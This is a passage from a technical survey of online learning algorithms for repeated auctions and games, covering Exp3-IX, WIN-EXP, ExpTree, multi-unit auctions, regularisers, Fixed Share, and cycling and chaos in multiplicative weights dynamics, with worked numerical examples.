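ℓ̂(b) = ℓ(b)/(p(b) + γ) if the bidder made bid b, and 0 if it didn't.

No estimate can now exceed 1/γ. With the common choice γ = η/2, a single round can divide a weight by at most exp(2) ≈ 7.4. In the example, the estimated loss falls from 10,000 to about 620.

On average, the new estimate equals the true loss times p(b)/(p(b) + γ), so it is too low. The error is small for bids the bidder makes often and large for rare ones. Rare bids therefore look better than they are and the bidder tries them more, which is the exploration the method is named for. Averaged over the bidder's own bids, the error is at most γN a round, so the bound on expected regret rises by γNT, from about 3,050 to 4,580 in the example. But a bound of order √(TN ln N) now holds with high probability for a single run, not only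 on average.

### Bidders who learn their value by winning

Exp3 treats the bids as unrelated, but bids in an auction are closely related, and a bidder can usually learn something about many of them from one result.

Feng and colleagues study a bidder who doesn't know what an item is worth until it wins one. An advertiser, for example, learns what a click is worth only when somebody clicks. But after each round the bidder does learn which bids would have won and at what price. In an auction for one item, it can work this out from the highest rival bid. For search ads, Google and Microsoft offer bid simulators that estimate the number of clicks and the cost at different bids.

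The WIN-EXP algorithm estimates each bid's loss by dividing by the probability of the outcome (winning or losing) instead of the probability of the bid. Let P be the bidder's probability of winning under its current bid probabilities. If the bidder wins, it learns the value and can compute u(b) for every bid that would have won. It sets ℓ̂(b) = (1 − u(b))/P for those bids and 0 for the rest. If it loses, it sets ℓ̂(b) = 1/(1 − P) for every bid that would have lost and 0 for the rest.

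For example, suppose the possible bids are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, all equally likely, and m is 0.3. Then P = 2/3. If the bidder wins, it learns that the item is worth 0.8, and the estimated losses are 0, 0.9 and 1.2. If it loses, they are 3, 0 and 0. Weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, these estimates average to the true losses of 1, 0.6 and 0.8. A bidder that wins with 0.4 also learns what a bid of 0.6 would have earned.

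There are only two outcomes, so the sum that equals N for Exp3 is at most 5 here, even though Feng and colleagues allow payoffs as low as −1. The regret is then at most √(10T ln N), which they round up to 4√(T ln N). With 101 bids and 10,000 rounds, √(10T ln N) is about 680, compared with a bound of about 6,100 for Exp3 with the same range of payoffs.

Feng and colleagues simulated search-ad auctions with 20 bidders and three slots. WIN-EXP had lower regret than Exp3 both against random rivals and when four of the rivals were also learning. A finer grid raised Exp3's regret but barely changed WIN-EXP's. WIN-EXP kept its advantage when they added noise to the click probabilities, and even when the bidder had to estimate the two curves from the results of its own bids.

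Choosing the grid is harder when the bidder doesn't know the value, because the rounding-up inequality requires b to be at most v and the bidder can't check that. Feng and colleagues instead use a grid finer than the smallest gap between any two rival bids. Achddou and colleagues object that the bidder would have to know this gap in advance.

### Letting rival bids draw the grid

Weed, Perchet and Rigollet (2015), in *Online learning in repeated auctions*, had already showed how to avoid a fixed grid in second-price auctions with unknown values. In these auctions the winner's bid doesn't affect the price, so two bids have different payoffs only if a rival bid falls between them. The rival bids seen so far divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and all bids within an interval would have earned the same total.

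Their algorithm, ExpTree, starts with one interval. After each round it splits the interval that contains m at m, and both parts inherit the old weight. It then estimates the payoffs from the outcome, much as WIN-EXP does, and updates the weights. The bidder picks an interval with probability proportional to its length times its weight, then draws a bid uniformly from that interval. Because the probability depends on length, a split by itself doesn't change the distribution of bids. In a small share of rounds the bidder ignores the weights and bids 0 or 1. This keeps the probabilities of winning and losing away from zero, which limits the size of the estimates.

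If the rivals don't react to the bidder, ExpTree's expected regret is at most 4√(T ln(1/Δ°)), where Δ° is the width of the final interval that contains the best bid. The number 1/Δ° takes the place of N. If the interval is 0.001 wide, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 1,050. But the bidder has to know Δ° and T to set the learning rate. Weed and colleagues remove this requirement with the doubling trick, but their bound becomes 48√(2T ln(1/Δ)), where Δ is the width of the narrowest interval. At a width of 0.001 that is about 17,800, which is more than a bidder could earn in 10,000 rounds. For rivals who do react, Weed and colleagues add a small constant to the numerator of each estimated payoff. Like the γ in Exp3-IX, this constant makes rare outcomes look better than they are.

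These bounds hold for any sequence of rival bids, but a bidder facing stationary rivals can sometimes do much better. Achddou and colleagues study first-price auctions where the values and the highest rival bids come independently from fixed distributions, and the bidder learns its value only by winning. In the worst case, regret still grows like √T. If the distribution of rival bids is smooth enough, the regret of their algorithm, which doesn't use exponential weights, grows at close to T^(1/3).

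### What the auction reveals

A bidder who knows its value in a first-price auction can achieve lower regret if the auction announces the winning price. Han and colleagues report from earlier work that the best possible regret is of order T^(2/3) when the bidder learns only whether it won, and of order √T when it also sees the winning price. They note that both results assume rival bids are drawn independently from one distribution.

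A rough calculation shows where T^(2/3) comes from. Suppose all bids earn the same on average, except those in one narrow range of width δ, which earn about δ more. There are about 1/δ ranges to check. Detecting a difference of δ in one of them takes about 1/δ² auctions, and the bidder loses about δ in each auction spent in a wrong range. The whole search therefore loses about (1/δ) · (1/δ²) · δ = 1/δ², while giving up on the search loses δT. These losses both equal T^(2/3) when δ = T^(−1/3).

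If the auction announces the winning price, a bidder who loses sees m and so has full feedback. A bidder who wins knows that every higher bid would also have won. Either way, the bidder learns the payoffs of all bids at or above its own, so when it estimates the payoff of bid b, it can divide by the probability of bidding b or less. With 101 equally likely bids, this reduces the sum in the regret bound from 101, its value for Exp3, to about 5.2.

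### Auctions for several units

Governments sell bonds and carbon permits in auctions for many identical units, and electricity markets work in a similar way. A bidder who wants K units submits K prices in descending order. With K = 10 and 101 possible prices, there are about 47 trillion such lists, so storing a weight for each is impractical.

In a pay-as-bid auction, where the bidder pays its own price for each unit it wins, the weights factorise. Galgana and Golrezaei (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions*, observe that whether the bidder wins its k-th unit depends only on its k-th price and on the rivals' bids. The total payoff of a list is therefore a sum with one term per unit, and its weight is a product of factors w_k(b_k). The only link between the factors is that the prices must not increase. The bidder can work backwards from the last unit:

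S_K(b) = w_K(b), and S_k(b) = w_k(b) · Σ S_{k+1}(b′), with the sum over all b′ ≤ b.

It then draws the first price with probability proportional to S₁, the second with probability proportional to S₂ among prices no higher than the first, and so on. This gives every list the same probability as ordinary exponential weights would, using 1,010 numbers instead of 47 trillion.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of this method is of order K^(3/2) · √T with full feedback and K^(4/3) · T^(2/3) with bandit feedback. Galgana and Golrezaei reduce these rates to K√T and K · T^(2/3) with a different algorithm that needs more computation. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in T.

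In a uniform-price auction every unit sells at the same price, and any of the bidder's K prices could set it, so the payoff doesn't split into one term per unit. A bidder who ignored the payoff's structure and ran a bandit algorithm over all lists of K prices would have regret of order T^((K+1)/(K+2)), which for ten units is T^(11/12). Earlier work split the payoff into terms that depend on two neighbouring prices and achieved regret of order K^(7/4) · T^(3/4).

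Potfer and colleagues reduced this to K^(4/3) · T^(2/3) in 2025. They noticed that if the bidder's own k-th price sets the market price, nothing else in the list matters. If a rival's bid sets it, all that matters is which two of the bidder's prices that bid falls between. Their algorithm therefore learns about individual prices and the gaps between them, which means estimating fewer quantities than learning about pairs. For ten units and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate falls from about 56,000 to 10,000, out of a possible payoff of 100,000.

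Some electricity markets, including those in France and Germany, publish all the winning bids. Potfer and colleagues show that bidders can use this information to reduce regret to order K^(5/2) · √T. This bound grows with T at the same rate as under full feedback, but its dependence on K is worse.

*Comparing Uniform Price and Discriminatory Multi-Unit Auctions through Regret Minimization* (2025) compares the two formats when rival bids are random. With full feedback, both have regret of order K√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so neither is harder to learn. With bandit feedback, the uniform-price auction is easier for small bidders. Regret in that auction is zero for a bidder who wants one unit, of order √T for one who wants two, and of order T^(2/3) in general. If the rivals each want a single unit and all bid in the same way, an algorithm for the uniform-price auction achieves regret of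 order √T, while no algorithm for the discriminatory (pay-as-bid) auction can improve on order T^(2/3).

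## Regularising terms that keep the updates stable

Follow the leader fails because a tiny change in the totals can shift all the probability from one bid to another. Exponential weights moves gradually because the formula for its probabilities is the solution to a problem that already includes a regulariser, a term in the learner's objective that penalises extreme probabilities or large changes in them. The regulariser doesn't appear in the formula itself. A bidder can add further terms to make the updates more stable, giving up some payoff in return.

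### Two objectives with the same solution

The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(b) ln p(b). It is zero when one bid is certain and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all N bids are equally likely. Suppose the bidder knows each bid's total payoff U(b) and chooses p to maximise

Σ p(b) · U(b) + (1/η) · H(p).

Without the second term, the solution would be to follow the leader. To solve the full problem, let W be the sum of the weights exp(ηU(b)), and let p* be the distribution that exponential weights would use, so that ηU(b) = ln p*(b) + ln W. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

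(1/η) · ( ln W − Σ p(b) ln(p(b)/p*(b)) ).

The remaining sum is the relative entropy of p from p*, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at p = p*.

In the four-round auction from earlier, the bids 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 had totals of 0.6, 1.2 and 0.8. At η = 1, always bidding 0.4 scores 1.2 on this objective, and choosing the three bids with equal probability scores 1.965. Exponential weights, which gives the bids probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, scores 1.997.

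The second objective needs only the latest payoffs u_t and the current distribution p_t:

Σ p(b) · u_t(b) − (1/η) · Σ p(b) ln(p(b)/p_t(b)).

The same substitution shows that the maximiser is proportional to p_t(b) · exp(η · u_t(b)), which is the usual update. Moving away from the current distribution carries a penalty of 1/η per unit of relative entropy. Suppose two bids are equally likely and the first has just earned 0.4 more than the second. Moving to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would raise the expected payoff by 0.04 if the round were repeated, and the relative entropy of this move is 0.02. At η = 1 the penalty is 0.02, and the bidder makes almost exactly this move. At η = 0.1 the penalty would be 0.2, so the bidder raises the first probability only to 0.51.

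Van der Hoeven calls the version based on totals "lazy" and the step-by-step version "greedy". The two are identical when the learning rate is constant. If the rate falls, they become the two rules that Deng and colleagues distinguished, of which only the lazy one is mean-based. The greedy version also loses its regret guarantee, because its bound then includes ln(1/p_t(b)), the relative entropy between the best bid b and the learner's current distribution. This term has no upper limit, since the learner may have given the bid that turns out best a probability close to zero.

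Xu and Tembine (2018), in *Lowest Unique Bid Auctions with Resubmission Opportunities*, interpret relative entropy as a cost that bidders incur when they change strategy. In these auctions, the lowest bid that nobody else has made wins. Bidders can make several bids on an item, paying a fee for each, so an action is a set of bids. Predictable bids are easy to match or undercut, and except in special cases there is no equilibrium without randomising. Each bidder estimates what its actions earn and maximises the second objective, using these estimates in place of the latest payoffs. If the cost of changing strategy is near zero, the maximum is close to the highest estimated payoff. If the cost is very high, the bidder keeps its current distribution and the maximum is close to what that distribution earns.

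In a simulation with two bidders, a budget of 6 and an item worth 8, the learned probabilities came close to the exact equilibrium. But the number of possible sets of bids grows exponentially with the number of allowed bids. A bidder who can make any combination of whole-cent bids up to five dollars has 2⁵⁰⁰ sets to choose from, so Xu and Tembine also propose a method based on random sampling.

### How stability limits regret

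With payoffs between 0 and 1, one round shifts at most tanh(η/4) of the total probability from some bids to others, which is slightly less than η/4. In the example with 101 bids and 10,000 rounds, where η is 0.061, that is at most about 1.5% a round.

This stability gives another proof of the regret bound. A bidder who could see each round's payoffs before bidding could use p_{t+1} in round t. Its payoff minus the penalty for changing its distribution would be the maximum of the second objective, which equals (1/η) · ln(W_t/W_{t−1}), where W_t is the sum of the weights after round t. Over the whole game, these amounts add up to (1/η) · ln(W_T/N). As in the earlier proof, this is at least U* − (ln N)/η, where U* is the total payoff of the best fixed bid. This bidder's regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η, even after the penalties are subtracted from its payoff.

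The real bidder has to use p_t. If a total probability of δ moves between p_t and p_{t+1}, it earns at most δ less than the early bidder in that round. It also avoids the early bidder's penalty for the move, which is at least 2δ²/η by Pinsker's inequality. The real bidder therefore falls behind by at most δ − 2δ²/η, which is never more than η/8. Over T rounds this gives (ln N)/η + ηT/8, the same bound as before. Orabona similarly splits the regret of every rule built on a regulariser into one part that depends on the size of the regulariser and another that depends on how far apart consecutive choices are.

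### An entropy bonus in every round

The entropy term in the first objective is counted only once, however long the game lasts, so the growing payoff totals eventually outweigh it. The bidder can make the entropy term's influence permanent by adding a bonus of τ · H(p), with τ > 0, to every round's payoff.

A small increase in p(b) changes the entropy at the rate −ln p(b) − 1. The −1 is the same for every bid and cancels. In effect, each bid earns u_t(b) − τ ln p_t(b), so a rare bid gets extra credit. Putting this into the usual update gives

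p_{t+1}(b) ∝ p_t(b) · exp(η(u_t(b) − τ ln p_t(b))) = p_t(b)^(1−ητ) · exp(η · u_t(b)),

with ητ below 1. Taking logarithms and repeating the step shows that a payoff from k rounds ago now has a weight of η(1 − ητ)^k instead of η. With η and τ both at 0.1, it loses half its influence after about 69 rounds.

If payoffs are constant, these weights sum to η/(ητ) = 1/τ, and the probabilities converge to values proportional to exp(u(b)/τ). The learning rate η affects how quickly they converge but doesn't change those values.

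The three bids in the four-round auction earned 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20 a round on average. If they earned exactly that in every round, with τ = 0.1 the probabilities would settle at about 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23. The bidder would earn 0.256 a round, 0.044 less than the best bid. This loss can never exceed τ ln N, here 0.11. The settled distribution maximises expected payoff plus τ · H(p), so its total is at least that of always making the best bid, which has zero entropy. The loss in payoff is therefore at most τ · H(p), which is at most τ ln N.

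Over 10,000 rounds, a loss of 0.044 a round adds up to about 440, while ordinary exponential weights with three bids and the best learning rate guarantees regret of at most 74. A bidder with a fixed τ therefore does not meet the formal definition of no regret. Setting τ to 0.001 lowers the maximum loss over the whole game to 11, but at η = 0.1 a payoff then takes about 6,900 rounds to lose half its influence.

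The bonus pays when the best bid changes. In the earlier 1,500-round auction, where the best bid changed from 0.2 to 0.4 after 1,000 rounds, ordinary exponential weights at η = 0.1 earned about 589 in the first part but only 7 in the second. With an entropy bonus of τ = 0.1, the bidder earns less in the first part, about 559. After the change, however, 0.4 becomes more likely than 0.2 within 41 rounds, and the second part brings in about 167. The total is 726 instead of 596. (An entropy bonus can also help several learners settle down together, which is a separate matter.)

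### A pull towards a reference distribution

An entropy bonus pulls the bidder towards equal probabilities, which are rarely a sensible way to bid. A bidder with a better default distribution q, such as the one that worked last month, can regularise towards q instead.

The mildest way is to start from q instead of from equal weights. In van der Hoeven's lazy version, this replaces the entropy term with a penalty of 1/η times the relative entropy from q. The first term of the regret bound changes from (ln N)/η to ln(1/q(b))/η, where b is the best fixed bid. In the example with 101 bids and 10,000 rounds, if q gives the best bid a probability of 20% and the bidder sets its learning rate to suit that probability, the bound falls from 152 to 90. If q gives that bid only 0.01%, the bound at the same rate is about 302.

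The starting distribution matters less and less as payoffs accumulate. For a lasting pull, the bidder subtracts τ times the relative entropy from q in every round. The update becomes

p_{t+1}(b) ∝ p_t(b)^(1−ητ) · q(b)^(ητ) · exp(η · u_t(b)),

and with constant payoffs the probabilities settle in proportion to q(b) · exp(u(b)/τ). Old payoffs fade exactly as they do with the entropy bonus, which is the special case where q is uniform.

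The loss depends on how good the reference q is. Take the example with average payoffs of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20, with τ at 0.1 again. If q is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the bidder loses only 0.008 a round compared with the best bid. If q is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it loses 0.097, more than twice as much as with the entropy bonus. The loss is at most τ ln(1/q(b)), where b is the best bid. If q gives b zero probability, this bound is infinite and the bidder never makes that bid.

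### Fixed Share

Fixed Share, the rule mentioned earlier for competing with a changing sequence of bids, also prepares the bidder for change. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published it in 1998. It first updates the probabilities as usual and then mixes in a small share α of the uniform distribution:

v(b) ∝ p_t(b) · exp(η · u_t(b)), and then p_{t+1}(b) = (1 − α) · v(b) + α/N.

No bid's probability falls below α/N, so a bid that starts to do well needs a payoff lead of only about ln(N/α)/η to become the most likely choice, however badly it did before.

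The rule is also ordinary exponential weights applied to whole sequences of bids, as *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains. The starting weight of a sequence is the probability of generating it by picking the first bid at random and then, before each later round, keeping the same bid with probability 1 − α or otherwise drawing a new one uniformly. There are N^T sequences, but the bidder stores only N numbers, because sequences with the same current bid have the same possible continuations, with the same probabilities, so their weights can be added together.

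The benchmark can now be a sequence that changes bids s times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound which, for payoffs between 0 and 1, says that regret against any such sequence is at most

(1/η) · [ (s + 1) ln N + s ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − s) ln(1/(1 − α)) ] + ηT/8.

Each change in the benchmark adds ln(N/α)/η to the regret bound, because the learner may have to bring a bid back from its lowest possible probability. The third term in the brackets accounts for the regret from sharing in the other rounds. With s = 0 and α = 0, the formula reduces to the bound for exponential weights.

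For 101 bids, 10,000 rounds and four changes, the best share is α = 4/9,999, or 0.04%, and the best learning rate is about 0.22. The regret guarantee is then 540, compared with 152 against a single bid. If the best bid never changes, sharing adds about α/η a round to the guarantee, or 19 over the whole game.

In the 1,500-round auction, the formula gives a share of 1/1,499 and a learning rate of about 0.24 if the best bid changes once. With these settings, Fixed Share earns about 771, compared with 800 for a perfectly timed switch. It does better than the entropy bonus here because it loses very little while the best bid stays the same.

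The bidder has to choose α and η for an expected number of changes, but it doesn't need to know when they will happen. It can also choose them for a given length of time: Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that suitable settings keep regret below √((n/2) · ln(eNn)) over every stretch of at most n rounds. For 101 bids and stretches of up to 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 79. Ordinary exponential weights has no comparable guarantee, and in the last 500 rounds of the example it earned 193 less than the best bid.

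Some bidders also pay to change their action. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) adds a cost D for each change and proves that a version of Fixed Share keeps regret, including these costs, below √(16Dn · ln(Nn)) on every stretch of up to n rounds. Quadrupling D only doubles the bound, because the learner uses a lower learning rate and changes its action less often.

Other variants of Fixed Share differ little in their guarantees:

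- In Herbster and Warmuth's original, a bid shares its weight only with the other bids. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), this replaces ln N with ln(N − 1) for each change, which hardly matters with 101 bids.
- The bidder can skip the mixing and maximise the second objective over distributions that give every bid at least α/N. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) uses this method. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues find its guarantee essentially equivalent, and in the example with four changes their bound comes to about 510.
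- The distribution mixed in doesn't have to be uniform. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) derives Fixed Share from mixing each update with an arbitrary fixed distribution, so a bidder could share towards a reference q and recover faster on the bids that q favours.

### Quadratic and logarithmic penalties

*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) describes regularisers as penalties that smooth the abrupt choice of the leader, and gives entropy and a quadratic penalty as the main examples. A third option, the log-barrier, penalises small probabilities much more heavily than either. In each case the bidder maximises Σ p(b) · U(b) minus 1/η times the penalty.

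| Regulariser | Penalty | Probability of bid b | After 4 rounds, η = 1 | After 400 rounds, η = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | ½ Σ p(b)² | ηU(b) − c, or 0 if that is negative | 0.07, 0.67, 0.27 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Entropy | Σ p(b) ln p(b) | exp(ηU(b))/W | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.002, 0.980, 0.018 |
| Log-barrier | −Σ ln p(b) | 1/(η(c − U(b))) | 0.30, 0.37, 0.32 | 0.13, 0.68, 0.18 |

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last two columns are for the bids 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the four-round auction, and the 400 rounds repeat those four rounds 100 times. With the quadratic penalty, the bidder drops a bid completely once that bid is 1/η behind the leader. With entropy, a bid's probability shrinks exponentially as the bid falls behind, and with the log-barrier it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the bid's deficit.

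Because the quadratic penalty lets probabilities reach zero, its lazy and greedy versions differ even at a constant learning rate. The lazy version keeps the totals, so a bid that has dropped out still has to make up its whole deficit. The greedy version adds η · u_t(b) to each current probability and then moves to the nearest valid distribution. A bid at zero stays there however much further it falls behind, and Orabona notes that such a rule keeps no information about the past except its latest choice. This helps in the 1,500-round auction, where the greedy quadratic rule at η = 0.1 moves 0.02 of probability from the old best bid to the new one in each round after the change. The switch takes 50 rounds, and the rule earns about 786 in total, more than Fixed Share.

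The quadratic penalty is not the better rule in general. With N bids and payoffs between 0 and 1, it guarantees regret of at most ½√(TN). In the example with 101 bids, that bound is 502, compared with 152 for exponential weights. Orabona finds more generally that, ignoring constants, the bound for exponential weights is between √(ln N/N) and √(ln N) times the quadratic one. The quadratic penalty has the advantage when only one or two payoffs stand out in each round. In a first-price auction, a single rival bid usually separates many winning bids from many losing ones, which favours exponential weights, especially on a fine grid.

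Van der Hoeven shows that gradient descent, the standard method based on a quadratic penalty, is a case of exponential weights over a continuous range of actions. In this case, the starting weights follow a normal distribution, and the learner plays the average action instead of drawing one at random.

The log-barrier makes the regret bound much larger under full feedback. Its penalty is infinite when all the probability is on one bid, so the bound has to compare the learner with a slightly mixed version of the best bid. The bound's first term becomes about (N ln T)/η instead of (ln N)/η. With 101 bids and 10,000 rounds, this term increases from 4.6/η to roughly 930/η.

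The penalty is more useful under bandit feedback. In the earlier Exp3 example, a single loss multiplied the weight of a bid with probability 0.0001 by exp(−30). With the log-barrier and the same learning rate, the same estimated loss raises 1/p from 10,000 to about 10,030, so the bid's probability falls by only 0.3%. The low probability that inflates the estimate also weakens its effect, and a single unlucky auction can't eliminate a rare bid. (Exp3-IX limits the damage by changing the estimate instead of the regulariser.)

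### Regularising the bid itself

In some auctions the payoff varies smoothly with the bid, so the bidder can adjust a single number and doesn't need to randomise. Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, study auctions that divide a resource, such as network bandwidth, in proportion to the bids. A bidder who bids z against a total of s from everyone else gets a share of z/(z + s) and pays z. Their main case has a payoff of

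a · ln(z/(z + s)) − z,

where a measures how much the bidder values the resource. The curve has a single peak, so small steps uphill can't leave the bidder stuck on a lower one, as they can in a first-price auction.

Online gradient descent and dual averaging both use a quadratic penalty on the bid. Online gradient descent, the greedy version, moves the last bid by η times the slope of the payoff curve and keeps the result within the allowed range. Dual averaging, the lazy version, sets the bid to η times the sum of all past slopes. If D is the width of the allowed range and G is the steepest possible slope, both guarantee regret of at most GD√T when the bidder knows the horizon T. The third rule, best response, has no regulariser. It makes the bid that would have been best against the others' last bids, and in general it has no regret guarantee.

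In simulations with ten identical bidders who all used the same rule, best response reached equilibrium after 7 rounds. Gradient descent took 19 rounds with a falling learning rate and 240 with a fixed one. Dual averaging took 311 rounds with a fixed rate and had not converged after 3,000 with a falling one. The formula suggests that this is because the quadratic penalty pulls the bid towards zero, and does so more strongly as the learning rate η falls. To hold the bid steady, the sum of past slopes has to keep growing, so the slope can't settle at zero, its value at the best bid.

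Gradient descent, too, was sometimes slower with a falling learning rate. When the ten bidders valued the resource very differently, it needed 533 rounds with a falling rate and 185 with a fixed one, while best response needed 8. Best response also earned the most on average. It can react fully to the last round here because bidders' best replies change only gradually when others change their bids. Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that it converges if the minimum bid is high enough, and the required minimum falls as the number of bidders grows.

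## Several learners at once: cycles, chaos and updates that damp them

A regret bound doesn't guarantee that a bidder's probabilities will settle, and they often don't when rivals are learning too. Two players' strategies can spiral outward around an equilibrium while their average play approaches it, and a large group of learners can swing between two options forever. Changes to the update rule can damp these movements, and some also lower regret when everyone adopts them.

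### Two players in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices agree, the matcher earns 1 and the mismatcher earns 0. If they differ, the payoffs are swapped. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose both players use exponential weights and, to leave chance aside for now, each updates on the expected payoffs of heads and tails against the other's current probabilities. Let x be the matcher's probability of heads and y the mismatcher's. Heads earns the matcher 2y − 1 more than tails, and the mismatcher 2x − 1 less. Each round therefore adds η(2y − 1) to the matcher's log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and subtracts η(2x − 1) from the mismatcher's.

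The table starts with the matcher slightly in favour of heads, at η = 1.

| Round | x | y | Average of x so far | Average of y so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The mismatcher moves towards tails to avoid the matcher, the matcher follows, and the mismatcher then moves back towards heads. One cycle takes about 14 rounds and raises the matcher's highest probability of heads from 0.60 to 0.85. At η = 0.1, a cycle takes about 126 rounds and raises that probability only to about 0.62.

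If both players adjusted continuously, they would travel round a closed loop. When they update in separate rounds, each player moves in a fixed direction for a whole round while the loop curves, so the pair lands slightly outside it. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the pair's distance from it, measured in log odds, by √(1 + η²/4), an increase of 11.8% at η = 1 and 0.125% at η = 0.1. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore slows the drift by a factor of about a hundred, but doesn't prevent it.

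The same thing happens in every zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) whose equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that the relative entropy of the equilibrium from current play never falls, and that play moves towards the boundary, where some action has probability close to zero. This holds even if the players use different or decreasing learning rates, and the paper also extends the argument to other regularisers.

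Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* independently proves the result and measures the drift. Relative entropy increases each round roughly in proportion to η² times the variance of the payoffs across a player's actions. If the learning rate is low enough and the equilibrium is unique, at least two probabilities keep falling arbitrarily close to zero and recovering.

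The players' average probabilities stay much closer to equilibrium. The matcher's log odds change by η(2y − 1) a round, so after T rounds the average of y differs from 1/2 by the total change in those log odds divided by 2ηT. The loops widen more and more slowly. At η = 1, the log odds swing between about −43 and 43 after 1,000 rounds, which keeps both averages within about 0.02 of 1/2. By then, each player spends long stretches choosing one face with near certainty, so in most rounds an opponent who knew the current probabilities would be almost certain to win. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the players had reached equilibrium.

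Regret is also low. After 10,000 rounds at η = 1, the two players' regrets add up to about 70, while the general upper bound at that rate is 1,251 for each player. For larger zero-sum games, Cheung points out that the standard argument for a fixed rate shows only that the averages come within a distance of order η of equilibrium. To get closer, a player needs a rate suited to the horizon or one that falls over time.

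Taking turns to update also helps. If the second player reacts to the first player's new probabilities instead of the old ones, their strategies no longer spiral outwards near equilibrium in matching pennies. But the path can remain hard to predict. Feng, Piliouras and Wang (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games*, simulated rock-paper-scissors with alternating updates from 400 starting points in a small square. The points ended up scattered over the whole range of strategies, with a variance about 400 times the original, so their average poorly predicted where any one of them would be.

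### Crowded roads

Learners can also fail to settle in games where their interests aren't opposed as they are in matching pennies. In a congestion game, all the players want to avoid each other, because an option gets worse as more players choose it.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) gives an example with two players and two roads. A road costs a player 0.5 if they are alone on it and 1 if both players take it. If each player chooses the first road with probability x, its expected cost is (1 + x)/2 and the second road's is (2 − x)/2. The difference is x − 1/2, so each round subtracts η(x − 1/2) from each player's log odds of choosing the first road.

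With η = 10 and a starting value of x = 0.40, the next five values are 0.64, 0.30, 0.76, 0.19 and 0.84. Play eventually alternates between about 0.145 and 0.855, because both players leave the busier road at the same time and make the other one too busy. At rates up to 8, the corrections are small enough for x to converge to 1/2.

The linear form of the update, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε · cost, behaves differently. With ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to η = 10 in the exponential form, it moves x from 0.40 to almost exactly 0.50 in one round. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear form converges in every congestion game, with any number of players, each with their own rate, provided that no factor reaches zero and the game's resting points are isolated. Congestion games have a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's cost when only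 that player switches. Under the linear update, the expected potential falls in every round until the probabilities stop changing.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the linear form. The linear form's factors have to stay positive, so ε can't exceed 1 when costs reach 1, while η has no upper limit. The exponential form also converges in this example at η = 1. And the linear form doesn't help in zero-sum games, where Bailey and Piliouras find the same drift to the boundary.

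If the two roads have different costs, the exponential form can become chaotic. With costs of 0.25 and 0.35 per user and η = 40, Palaiopanos and colleagues find a cycle that repeats every three rounds. Li and Yorke proved that a one-dimensional rule with a three-round cycle also has cycles of every length, and that from uncountably many starting points play never settles into any cycle. The paths from any two of these points repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart.

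Both examples rely on the two players starting with identical probabilities. If their probabilities differ, the player more likely to take the first road sees less traffic there than the other player does. The difference between their log odds then grows every round, until each player has a road to themselves. Thousands of drivers can't separate this way because they have to share the roads.

### Learning rate times demand

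Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, replace the two players with a large population. Total traffic is M, a share x takes the first road, and each road's cost is proportional to its traffic. If b is the first road's share in equilibrium and the two roads' cost coefficients add up to 1, each round subtracts ηM(x − b) from the log odds. Only the product of the learning rate and the traffic matters. The equilibrium is stable as long as

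ηM ≤ 2/(b(1 − b)).

For b = 0.5 the limit is 8, and for b = 0.7 it is about 9.5. At η = 0.01, two equal roads can therefore carry 800 units of traffic before play becomes unstable. If traffic doubles, drivers have to halve their learning rate to keep play stable.

Above the limit, two equal roads always produce a cycle between two values. As traffic grows, unequal roads produce cycles of two rounds, then four, and eventually chaos. The average of x over time still converges exactly to b.

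The swings cost drivers time. Let V be the long-run variance of x around b. Chotibut and colleagues show that regret per round tends to M · V, and that total travel cost is

1 + V/(b(1 − b))

times the lowest possible. With equal roads and ηM = 10, x alternates between 0.145 and 0.855 as in the two-player example. V is then 0.126, and drivers pay about 50% more than they would in equilibrium. As M grows, the cost approaches twice the minimum, with nearly everyone on the same road in every round. The usual efficiency measure for such games, the cost of the worst equilibrium relative to the minimum, gives no warning, because here it is exactly 1.

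All of this is consistent with the regret guarantee. Costs range up to M/2, so the term ηL²/8 in the bound allows regret of up to 0.31M a round at ηM = 10, and the actual regret is 0.126M. A learning rate that falls over time eventually restores stability, but a large population may stay unstable for a very long time first. If traffic keeps growing as the rate falls, the instability can last forever.

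Later work finds the problem in many variants:

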